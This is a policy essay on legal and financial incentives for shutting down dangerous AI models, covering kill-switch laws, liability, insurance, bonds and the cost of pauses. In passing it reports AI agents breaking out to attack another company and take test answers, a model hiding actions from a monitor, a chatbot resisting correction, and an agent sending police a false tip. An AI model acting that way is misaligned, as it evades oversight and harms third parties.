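Article 93 lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, even if no incident has occurred. The Commission has been able to enforce the article since August 2026. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

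For a company that earned $183 million a day for a full year, 3% of turnover would be about $2 billion. That is several times what the operator in the example gains by continuing to run for 14 days. But the EU sets the maximum as a single sum, while the operator gains another $41 million every day, so after about seven weeks it would have gained more than the fine. The Commission also calculates the maximum from the previous year's turnover, which understates the size of a company growing as fast as the leading AI developers.

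The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is much weaker on shutdown. It does not require anyone to stop a model or give any official the power to order it. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

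The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). An analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers reduced it from $10 million.

| Law | Conduct punished | Maximum fine | Time in which an operator earning $183 million a day would take in that sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Breaking a reporting duty or the company's own plan | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
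| AI Kill Switch Act (not yet law) | Lacking a required control | $2 million a day | 16 minutes of each day |
| AI Kill Switch Act (not yet law) | Defying an order | $20 million a day | 2 hours 37 minutes of each day |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Refusing to restrict or withdraw a model | 3% of annual turnover | 11 days |

SB 53 could still punish a developer for failing to stop a model if the developer's own plan promised to stop it. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Perez found that the published safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI include commitments to delay development or release in some circumstances, but none provides for stopping a model already in use. A company could follow its policy and still leave a dangerous model running.

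The small penalty matters less if the purpose of SB 53 is to gather information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, describes it as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policies, and notes that New York and Illinois have followed similar approaches. Reports of failed shutdowns would help Congress decide how large a fine to set. But as introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties. According to a later summary by one of its sponsors, the bill would keep state laws that are more protective.

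### The seven binding provisions

Seven of the forty laws, standards and company policies in Perez's survey contain binding provisions on stopping AI systems: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act.

Some of these laws have little to do with dangerous systems. The California act requires a developer to withdraw a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labels that identify AI-made content. The Chinese rules mostly concern illegal content and the security of online services. Only the EU act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law target systems in operation. Under the Korean law, the head of any central government agency can ask a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Because so many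 officials have this power, it is unclear who would use it in an emergency.

Vietnam's law has the most complete arrangement. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, which can also demand a suspension. The law took effect only in March 2026, so there has been little time to see whether it works.

The survey covers what laws require, not how often companies obey them or authorities enforce them. It also leaves out general laws that can stop an AI system without mentioning AI, such as the US export controls that stopped one in June 2026. The count of seven therefore understates what governments can do, but it shows how few have planned for it.

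### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading is the closest precedent for a legal duty to control software that acts faster than people can follow. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a market access rule for brokers whose computers send orders to stock exchanges. Brokers must have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset limits on the money at risk. They must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

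Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, broke the rule in 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician missed one of eight servers when installing new trading software. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened on 1 August, the old code repeatedly sent orders because a change made in 2005 had disconnected the function that detected when an order was complete. It made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

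Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic e-mails about the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped trading when the account passed it. Knight had no procedure for halting the order system and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those too.

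The SEC fined Knight $12 million and made it hire an independent consultant. The case was the regulator's first under the market access rule, according to Courthouse News. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the loss pushed the company to the edge of bankruptcy.

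Knight is a useful test of financial incentives because it bore most of the loss itself, although its orders also gave some other traders worse prices and some better ones. Its managers had a strong reason to stop the system immediately. They failed because they did not understand what was happening and had not prepared a way to stop it. Making AI operators pay for all the harm they cause would therefore make them more willing to stop a system, but would not guarantee that they could.

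The possible loss should also have made Knight prepare. The SEC found that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the disaster. If such checks had cost $100,000 a year, they would have paid for themselves by lowering the yearly chance of a $460 million loss by one in 4,600. Adding a $12 million fine to that loss would hardly have changed the calculation. Knight neglected the check because it had not seriously considered that the order system might malfunction, and a larger fine does little to make managers guard against a danger they have not noticed.

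A legal duty to maintain controls should help, because it makes someone look for missing ones. Knight's staff reviewed their controls when the SEC's market access rule took effect, but they mostly listed the ones they had and confirmed that those worked. They did not ask what would happen if the order system itself failed. An AI operator could comply with the AI Kill Switch Act in the same way, by listing four shutdown commands and never testing them on a system out of control. This is another reason for the law to require unannounced drills. Knight's failure does not show that the market access rule is useless, though, because the SEC would have no case to bring against a broker whose controls prevented a disaster.

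AI regulators could also copy the automatic limits. An operator might set its payments agent to halt after moving $1 million in an hour, unless a person approved more. Nobody would then have to choose between sales and safety while the agent was running. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the ability to stop a system but does not require an automatic trigger. These triggers suit dangers that a computer can measure, such as the amount of money moved or the number of files deleted. They would be much less reliable against a model helping criminals plan an attack, because its answers might look like ordinary technical advice.

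### Shareholders pay, managers decide

One objection to company fines is that they fall on shareholders, who do not decide whether to stop a system. Even a manager who owns shares would lose little. A $280 million fine is 0.028% of the value of a $1 trillion company, so a manager with $10 million of its shares would lose about $2,800. That loss would barely influence a manager who is $180,000 better off leaving the system running. The $360,000 personal penalty described earlier for ignoring a warning would be a much stronger deterrent, though it is a tiny fraction of the company fine.

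The fine can still influence managers indirectly. A board whose company might lose $730 million a year has good reason to ask whether the off switch works, and to dismiss an executive who let it fall into disrepair. But the AI Kill Switch Act would fine only the company, and would not require the board to hold managers responsible.

The yearly certificate required by the market access rule is meant to involve the chief executive. This failed at Knight, where the chief executive's certificate for 2012 stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error that the chief executive had not noticed, and its order was against the firm alone.

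The chief executive of an AI company would find it harder to sign a certificate without reading it if it contained specific claims that could turn out to be false. The certificate might have to state the date of each shutdown drill, how long the slowest one took and which faults remained. Congress could then penalise the chief executive personally for any statement they knew to be untrue. This would make it risky to claim that an untested switch worked, without punishing an honest misjudgement about danger.

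### The danger of misuse

Government officials may also misuse a power to stop AI systems. The bill would limit them by requiring an incident, a proportionate response, consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, a report to Congress, and court review if the operator requests it. But it defines some incidents so broadly that a model that hid a trivial action from a monitoring program would qualify, even if nobody was in danger. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began adding a political theme to unrelated answers and, according to Perez's data, resisted the first attempts to correct it. An official who disliked a chatbot's politics could describe similar behaviour as pursuing an unintended goal and order a shutdown.

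The operator would have to obey the order while appealing it. If it took the full 48 hours to appeal and the Secretary took the full five days to answer, the operator in the example would lose $385 million before learning the result, and the bill offers no compensation. Heavy fines would make operators obey unjustified orders as well as justified ones. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring evidence of serious harm and by making every order expire after a week unless a judge extended it. Officials could still act quickly in an emergency, but could not keep a product off the market for months without a judge's approval.

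O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, warns that hackers could misuse a compulsory kill switch. The Clipper Chip was a 1993 US government encryption device that had a built-in way for officials to read messages, and researchers found a serious flaw in it a year later. O'Grady argues that a kill switch would likewise be a deliberate weakness in systems that banks and power grids increasingly depend on, and that foreign governments would hesitate to use American AI if Washington could have it shut off.

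The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weak in one respect, because the AI Kill Switch Act would not give the government its own key. It would order the company to act, and companies that run models on their own or rented servers can already cut off access to them. But the worry about hackers is reasonable if a single command can disconnect every hospital and bank that uses a model. That risk gives operators another reason to limit what one person can shut down alone.

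The government would still have the power if the bill were rejected. Besides the export-control order against Anthropic, officials persuaded OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026. Perez notes that OpenAI complied under protest, although the government's only leverage was voluntary agreements. The bill's written grounds, deadlines and court review would improve on both episodes, but officials could still bypass them by using export controls or informal pressure.

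## Can liability and insurance make operators want a working shutdown?

The AI Kill Switch Act depends on officials acting in time. Liability law instead relies on victims suing the operator for damages. Damages make the operator bear more of the harm, so liability could close the $570 million gap without anyone ordering a shutdown. How much of the gap it closes depends on what victims have to prove and whether the operator can pay.

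### Negligence and strict liability

Most US injury cases depend on negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. In those cases, an operator that takes reasonable care owes nothing, even if someone is hurt. Judges often follow a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 and ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the chance of that harm. In the bank payment systems example, taking the model off sale costs $770 million and avoids $2 billion of expected harm, so leaving it on sale would be negligent.

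Under strict liability, the operator pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay anyone the animal injures. Another example is blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected even when everyone is careful.

If courts never made mistakes, either rule would lead the operator to stop the model. But victims often cannot prove negligence, which lowers the damages the operator expects to pay.

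| Rule | Expected cost of running on | Cost of stopping | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2 billion | $770 million | Stop |
| Negligence, always proved | $2 billion | $770 million | Stop |
| Negligence, proved 30% of the time | $600 million | $770 million | Run on |

The operator gains by stopping only if victims have at least a 38.5% chance of proving their case. Proving it may be hard for now. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, victims would have to show what was wrong with a company's testing, monitoring or safeguards, while the industry is still working out what safeguards are reasonable.

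Courts could keep negligence as the standard but make it easier to prove. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model does something closely resembling a deliberate wrong or a crime, the victim should be able to take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. In the example, this would help if it raised the chance of proof from 30% to 40%.

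An operator's liability depends as much on the kind of loss as on the liability rule. In negligence cases, US courts generally do not let people recover purely financial losses from a stranger, so a shop that lost a week's sales because attackers had shut down its bank might get nothing. Strict liability for dangerous activities has also traditionally covered only physical injury and property damage. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty of care to cover some financial harm. Until they do, the operator would not have to pay much of the $100 billion in the example under either rule.

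### When a working off switch becomes evidence

Negligence law can also discourage an operator from building an off switch. A jury will easily see what a company should have done if it had a switch that worked in 15 minutes, received a warning and left the model running. But if the company had no quick way to stop the model, the victim has to argue that it should have built one.

Suppose victims would win 80% of the time against an operator that ignored a working switch, but only 30% of the time against one that had no switch. As before, the switch costs $10 million a year to maintain, and there is a 5% chance each year of a warning like the one about the payment systems. With a switch, ignoring the warning would cost the operator $1.6 billion in expected damages, so it would stop the model and lose $770 million instead. Without a switch, it would face expected damages of $600 million.

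| Operator's average yearly cost | With a switch | Without a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $48.5 million | $30 million |
| Strict liability | $48.5 million | $100 million |

Under a negligence rule, the operator is therefore $18.5 million a year better off without a switch. Strict liability reverses this, because the operator pays for the damage whether or not it could have prevented the attack.

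These numbers overstate the temptation to have no switch at all, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can always cut off access somehow, and a jury would know that. The company is more likely to be tempted to leave its shutdown procedure untested, or to avoid writing down which test result should trigger it.

A court can also find that leaving out a precaution was negligent. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few owners supplied them at the time. If courts took the same view of off switches, operators would no longer be tempted to go without one once victims had a 48.5% chance of winning against an operator that did. A law requiring a switch would help too, since US courts often treat breaking a safety law as negligence in itself.

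Even under strict liability, operators would have some reason not to keep evidence, because victims would still have to prove which system harmed them. OpenAI's records helped it trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, and a company with poorer records might never have been identified. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios, but a company cannot preserve records it never made. Ramakrishnan considers this a general flaw of liability, which gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new dangers. He concludes that outside experts or officials must also check that developers investigate and disclose them.

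Another remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that limits an operator's liability if it meets set conditions. Those conditions must include using the shutdown switch when necessary, as well as having one. If a law capped damages at $5 billion for any operator that passed its shutdown drills, ignoring the warning in the example would cost only $100 million in expected damages, and the operator would leave the model on. The law could instead limit damages only for operators that pass their drills and also stop the system when a test result crosses a preset level.

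### The strict liability proposals of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in revived interest in strict liability. A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argued that courts should treat advanced AI like dynamite or nuclear waste, because no safeguard can remove all its risk to computer systems. A court that did so might let victims claim full damages from either the company hosting a model or the company using it.

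Several proposals in Congress would make it easier to sue. In October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed making the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House, drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third-party victims matter most here because they have no contract with the operator and cannot ask it for a safer product.

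Some of the bills use the words "strict liability" in a narrower sense than Porcaro does. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would let people sue over an unreasonably dangerous "defective condition", as well as over careless design, missing warnings and broken promises, according to Drug & Device Law (2025). Victims would still have to prove a defect. A missing shutdown mechanism might well count as one, but it would be harder to argue that a product is defective because managers chose not to use a working mechanism.

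The Trump administration has also embraced lawsuits as an alternative to new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported doubts among experts that existing US law covers rogue agents at all. If it does not, the administration's approach will do little until Congress passes one of these bills.

The EU has gone further with its new product liability directive, which treats commercial software as a product from 9 December 2026. People will be able to claim for harm caused by a defect without proving that the company was careless. If a company refuses a court's order to disclose evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective, which makes hiding a failed shutdown test riskier. But only individuals can claim, mainly for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a bank hit by an attack would need another legal basis for its claim.

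The main case against strict liability is that operators do not capture all the benefits of their systems. Suppose stopping the model would cost its customers $1.5 billion on top of the operator's $770 million. An operator liable for all the harm would still stop the model, so society would lose $2.27 billion to avoid $2 billion of harm. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because a court can count the benefits to customers when it decides what was reasonable.

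Kahn warns that strict liability might also reduce the release of open-source models, because their developers could not limit what users did with them. It might also push AI companies into their customers' businesses, since a developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes has a reason to run the service itself. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would therefore use such liability only where it deters harm better than negligence does, with fixed benefits modelled on workers' compensation. For financial and legal advice, he would keep existing law, with strict liability when a system fails to carry out an instruction correctly. That last rule could cover the payments agent from the earlier example.

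### Developer or customer: does it matter who pays?

Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the administration's approach sets up a fight over who pays. An economic model suggests that for ordinary accidents the outcome may matter less than the companies think.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one developer that sells several competing businesses access to its AI. Accidents cost the businesses money through fines and lost reputation, but cost the developer nothing directly. The developer chooses how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each business over the fee the business pays. The businesses can add their own safety work before they compete for consumers.

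The developer still has a reason to invest, because businesses will pay more for a safer model. But it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a better shutdown mechanism would save a hundred business customers $1 million each in expected losses, and the developer could recover half of that through higher fees. It would then spend at most $50 million on a mechanism worth $100 million to its customers.

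Tsoy measures safety investment by the amount of training data collected to make the model safer. When the businesses pay by subscription and still do some safety work themselves, the developer's investment, compared with the amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit, is

*developer's investment ÷ best investment for the industry = φ^(1/(1 − ρ))*

Here *φ* is the developer's bargaining power and *ρ* is how well its general safety work carries over to each customer's use, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If both are one half, the developer makes only a quarter of the investment that would be best for the industry. In this case the businesses make up the shortfall, so the final product is no less safe, but the work costs more than necessary.

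Customers cannot make up for a missing shutdown in the same way. A travel company can cut off its own booking agent, but it cannot stop the developer's AI model for everyone else. The company also has to know whether the developer's shutdown works before it will pay extra for it. The economic model assumes that businesses know how much the developer has invested when they bargain, but in reality they would need an outside tester's results.

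Tsoy also considers a law that moves part of the businesses' existing liability to the developer. The developer raises its fees to cover the cost, and safety investment does not change. By contrast, new liability for harm that nobody paid for before usually increases investment, although it can reduce it when the accidents are hard to prevent and the extra cost mostly shrinks everyone's profits. Lawmakers should therefore worry more about the victims who receive nothing than about how developers and their customers split the cost.

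Tsoy's result depends on the parties negotiating fees and on companies being able to pay. Many small customers accept a developer's standard terms, and a bankrupt company cannot pay all it owes. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks.

### When the company cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed why liability deters too little when a company can cause more harm than it can pay for. Such a company is judgment-proof because a court cannot collect more than the company has.

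If the operator in the bank example is worth $20 billion, a 2% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $400 million, which is less than the $770 million it would lose by shutting the model down. It therefore leaves the model on, even under strict liability with perfect courts. It would gain by shutting the model down only if it were worth more than $38.5 billion.

Shavell found that negligence can work better here, because a careful company escapes liability altogether. Suppose the operator can pay $50 billion, and stopping would cut the chance of an attack from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, stopping reduces its expected liability by 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, which is less than stopping costs. Under a negligence rule that courts apply correctly, stopping removes the full expected liability of 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion, which is more than stopping costs, so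 the operator stops. An operator with limited assets may therefore respond better to negligence, while strict liability deals better with the unused switch.

The largest developers could pay for many disasters, but some smaller operators could not. Character.AI, which faced lawsuits over harm to children, had filed for bankruptcy by mid-October 2026, according to Kahn. People who win damages from a bankrupt company usually share what remains with its other creditors. Even a company with a trillion-dollar market value could not count on having that much to pay out, because its shares would collapse after a disaster.

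### Punitive damages for near misses

Some disasters would cause more harm than a company could pay for, so the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes charging companies for the risk of such disasters while they can still pay. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he discusses letting people sue over "nearly catastrophic" events. The court would add punitive damages, a sum beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the much worse outcome the company had risked.

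For the operator worth $20 billion, the expected harm is $2 billion but the expected damages are only $400 million, leaving $1.6 billion uncovered. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the fault first causes a minor intrusion costing the victim $1 million, after which the operator fixes the fault. Punitive damages of $16 billion for that intrusion would add the missing $1.6 billion to the operator's expected costs. An award of $3.7 billion would be enough to make stopping cheaper.

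The Hugging Face break-in might have been such a case. The agents took fairly harmless material, mostly answers to a test, so ordinary damages would be small compared with the danger of agents that escape and attack other companies. A weaker candidate is the case of an Anthropic agent that tried to fill in US visa applications and sent police a false tip about a murder. The incident disturbed the governments involved but had little connection to a catastrophe.

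Courts would need to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that never happened, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred. US law is another obstacle, because courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that they should rarely reach ten times the victim's loss. For a $1 million intrusion, that would usually mean less than $10 million. The Supreme Court has sometimes allowed a higher ratio where much greater harm nearly happened, so Weil's idea has some chance, but $16 billion would go far beyond any precedent.

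A bill of that size would also give operators a strong reason to hide near misses. The proposal could therefore work only if operators had to report them and outsiders could inspect company records.

### How an insurer could reward a tested shutdown

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, strict liability for some harms, and punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophes.

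Insurance pays victims even if the operator has no money. It also creates moral hazard, unless the insurer charges careless operators more. Shavell pointed out that compulsory cover restores the incentive to take care only when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. An insurer can observe an AI operator's shutdown drill.

Suppose an operator buys $500 million of cover, and a tested shutdown lowers the yearly chance of a claim for the full amount from 2% to 1%. If the insurer charges the expected claim plus 25%, the yearly premium falls from $12.5 million to $6.25 million. This saving would pay for most of the $10 million yearly upkeep. It would cover the full cost only if the operator bought at least $800 million of cover.

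An insurer can do more by making the test a condition of cover. An operator that skipped its quarterly drill would risk losing the $500 million when it needed it. After heavy losses from ransomware, many insurers similarly began to require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. In 2022 the US insurer Travelers sued a customer, saying it had misstated its use of this protection, and the customer agreed to cancel the policy. But Travelers discovered the problem only after the customer had been attacked.

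Inspections by insurers could find a faulty shutdown mechanism before it leads to a claim. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in the United States in 1866 after a series of deadly explosions, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. An AI insurer could send testers to choose the date of a shutdown drill and check the logs afterwards. It would have a financial reason to pick demanding testers, because it would pay for losses caused by faults they missed. The operator could still shop around for a lenient insurer, so a compulsory scheme would need minimum standards for the tests.

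Insurance does much less to persuade an operator to use its shutdown when the danger is huge. If engineers report a 2% chance of the $100 billion attack, the insurer expects to pay 2% of its $500 million limit, or $10 million. It has no financial stake in the other $99.5 billion, so it would not spend $770 million to have the model stopped.

Requiring operators to carry more insurance would narrow this gap, but insurers may be unable to provide it. The owner of each US nuclear plant must carry about $500 million of insurance, and after a serious accident all the owners would contribute to a shared pool, bringing the total to about $16 billion. Even that would cover less than a sixth of the harm in the bank example.

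### What insurers cover, and what they exclude

Insurers disagree about whether they can price AI risk. Douglas explains in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that liability law depends on what a company could foresee and what caused the harm, and that both are hard to establish when nobody fully understands how a model fails.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI-related harm from their coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the US industry, introduced optional clauses that stop general business liability policies from covering harm caused by generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for some of its professional and management liability policies, covering almost any use or development of AI. AIG, Great American and Berkley asked US regulators in 2025 for permission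 to offer such exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own.

Other insurers sell AI cover as a separate product. Munich Re has insured companies against errors by AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling policies that pay when a model performs worse than expected and causes a loss. Armilla assesses the model first, so a developer with better test results can get cover more easily. These policies mostly suit the losses a business suffers when its chatbot makes a mistake, rather than the harm done to strangers when an agent escapes and attacks them.

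The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up that launched in 2025, comes closer to the boiler insurers. It combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard and repeated technical tests. These tests could easily include an unannounced shutdown drill. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any insurer already requires one, because insurers rarely publish the questions they ask or the conditions they negotiate with large customers.

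The leading developers have struggled to buy enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though another of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. Even $300 million is only 0.3% of the harm in the bank example. An executive at Aon, a large insurance broker, said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a developer's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

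Losses that hit many customers at once are a particular difficulty for AI insurance. House fires in different cities are mostly independent, so premiums from many owners can cover a few losses. But thousands of businesses may use the same model, and one fault could harm them all on the same day. An insurer with many customers therefore benefits much more than any one of them if the developer can withdraw the faulty model quickly, so the insurer has a good reason to test whether the developer can.

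### A bond that limits liability

An operator can also post a bond, which is money it deposits before deploying a system and loses if the system causes harm. A bond helps with judgment-proof companies because the money is already set aside when victims claim it. For the payments agent, which earned $1 million a day and had a 10% chance of costing others $30 million, a $10 million bond would make the operator's expected loss equal to its income, and a larger bond would make stopping the better choice.

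Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, combine a bond with a safe harbour. The operator's agent runs only inside agreed limits, which hardware checks. If it causes verified harm there, the operator loses the bond but owes nothing more. Outside the limits, its liability has no cap. In simplified form, its expected profit is

*profit from running − (chance of verified harm × bond) − liability for leaving the limits − cost of posting the bond*

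The people affected by the agent also decide whether it may run. Before each period, they pay into one fund to support it or another to halt it. For each side, the system adds the square roots of the payments and squares the total, so that many small payments count for more than one large one. If five supporters each pay 4 units, their side scores (5 × √4)² = 100. One opponent who pays 36 units, more than all the supporters together, scores only 36, so the agent can run if the other conditions are met.

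If support is high enough, the agent receives a licence for a limited amount of computing power. When the licence expires or runs out, the chips stop. Nobody at the operator has to choose to give up income by shutting the agent down, because it stops unless others renew its licence. Independent evaluations set a safety ceiling, and no amount of support can authorise the agent to exceed it.

The operator has a reason to keep containment working because it is liable for more if the agent breaks out. Inside the limits, the payments agent's operator risks only its $5 million bond, an expected loss of $500,000 a day. If the agent breaks out and the risk stays the same, the operator is liable for the full $30 million, an expected loss of $3 million a day. But a $5 million bond is too small to make the operator stop an agent that is dangerous inside its limits, since the agent still earns $1 million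 a day. The vote and the safety ceiling would have to stop it, or the bond would have to be at least $10 million.

The threat of unlimited liability also works only if the operator has money to lose. If it owned only $1 million besides the $5 million bond, leaving the limits would raise its expected loss from $500,000 to $600,000, which would give it very little extra reason to maintain containment. A regulator could ask for proof of other assets or insurance before granting the safe harbour.

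The hardware can confirm which model ran and how much computing power it used, but not whether it harmed anyone. An auditor or a court-like body has to decide that, and its decision can be appealed. Chandra and colleagues also leave open how to stop a persuasive agent from influencing the people who vote on it. They intend the design for agents whose effects are limited and reversible, such as one that allocates a city's electricity, and rule it out where the harm could be catastrophic. The design only pauses an agent for review, so an operator would still need a way to shut it down immediately in an emergency.

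## Who pays for a pause?

Fines, damages and bonds encourage an operator to stop a dangerous system by making it more expensive to keep running. Lowering the cost of stopping can have the same effect. In the example of the bank payment systems, the operator loses $770 million by taking its model off sale for 14 days, but expects to bear only $200 million of the harm if it keeps selling it. It would stop if its cost of stopping fell below $200 million. Customers, suppliers, insurers or taxpayers would then pay the rest, and an operator that doesn't pay the full cost of its pauses may take less care to avoid needing them.

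### The 90-day test

Sharma wants boards, before each launch, to model how much a 90-day delay would cost. The model should cover cash, forecasts, pay, the computing bills that continue during the delay, and the company's obligations to customers. Sharma calls the 90 days "a stress test, not a universal standard". The aim is to find out whether using the safeguard would itself cause a financial crisis.

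The harshest version of the test for Anthropic assumes that it sells nothing for 90 days. Based on the revenue it first reported for the third quarter of 2026, $16.8 billion, it would lose about $16.4 billion in revenue, or 12.5% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it had on hand. The slightly higher revenue in the amended prospectus raises the loss to $16.6 billion. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, so the higher loss would be 11.3% of the available money.

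This overstates the sales that Anthropic would lose, because delaying a launch takes nothing off the market. Even the government's order of June 2026 left the company's other models on sale. A better estimate is the growth that a delay would prevent. Anthropic's sales rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, so a delay that held them at the second-quarter level would have lost the company that amount, about 4% of its reserves. The loss would be smaller if much of the growth came from existing models, and larger if customers left for a rival.

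The $16.4 billion also excludes bills that fall due during the pause. Anthropic has to spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure within 12 months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If the payments are spread evenly over the year, about $17 billion would fall due in 90 days. The company's third-quarter operating expenses were $17.5 billion, including a $2 billion non-cash charge for donations. With no sales, Anthropic would need about $32 billion to pay the commitments and the other expenses for 90 days. That total counts much of the computing twice and is still less than a quarter of $131 billion.

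Anthropic's share sale in November added to this, although some of the money may have gone to existing shareholders. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that existing shareholders keep the proceeds from any shares they sell. Even without the money from the sale, Anthropic could afford to pause for 90 days.

Lost growth is a bigger obstacle. The $70 billion due within a year is slightly more than a year of sales at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic has ordered computing power for a much larger business than it has now. Suppose its sales would have grown by 20% a quarter, but a delayed model held them at $17 billion for one quarter before growth resumed. The company would take in about $18 billion less over the year, more than it would lose by closing completely for 90 days. It might recover some of this income later, but it would miss its forecasts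 in the meantime.

The essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, written in June 2026, makes a similar argument about Anthropic's value. It cites an estimate by PitchBook, a financial data firm, that a valuation near $1 trillion makes sense only if annual sales reach $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030. The essay concludes that Anthropic could not pause alone because of its investors and computing contracts. The company's six-week training delay in November, after which its shares rose, shows that this conclusion was too strong. But investors might react differently to a pause that visibly set back sales.

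The cost of a pause also depends on the type of computing contract. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing power under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In a long pause, it could let some of the short-term commitments lapse. Nolan reports that it plans to replace them with cheaper long-term capacity, which will lower its costs in normal times but leave it with more bills it can't escape during a pause.

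A long contract for computing power can let the buyer leave early. According to the investment site inter.capital, Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a pause, it would owe about $3.75 billion more. But it would also lose the capacity, so a right to suspend payments without ending the contract would suit it better. SpaceX would then bear the cost, though it could rent the idle chips to someone else while computing power is scarce.

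### Why customers make a withdrawal expensive

In 2023, when few businesses depended on an AI model, O'Brien and colleagues described the obstacles to withdrawing one. A full shutdown can break the products that customers have built on the model and send those customers to a competitor. In some industries, people could die. The developer may also face lawsuits and damage to its reputation. O'Brien and colleagues expected that as more people relied on AI, customers, shareholders and perhaps even regulators would press developers to leave a faulty model on.

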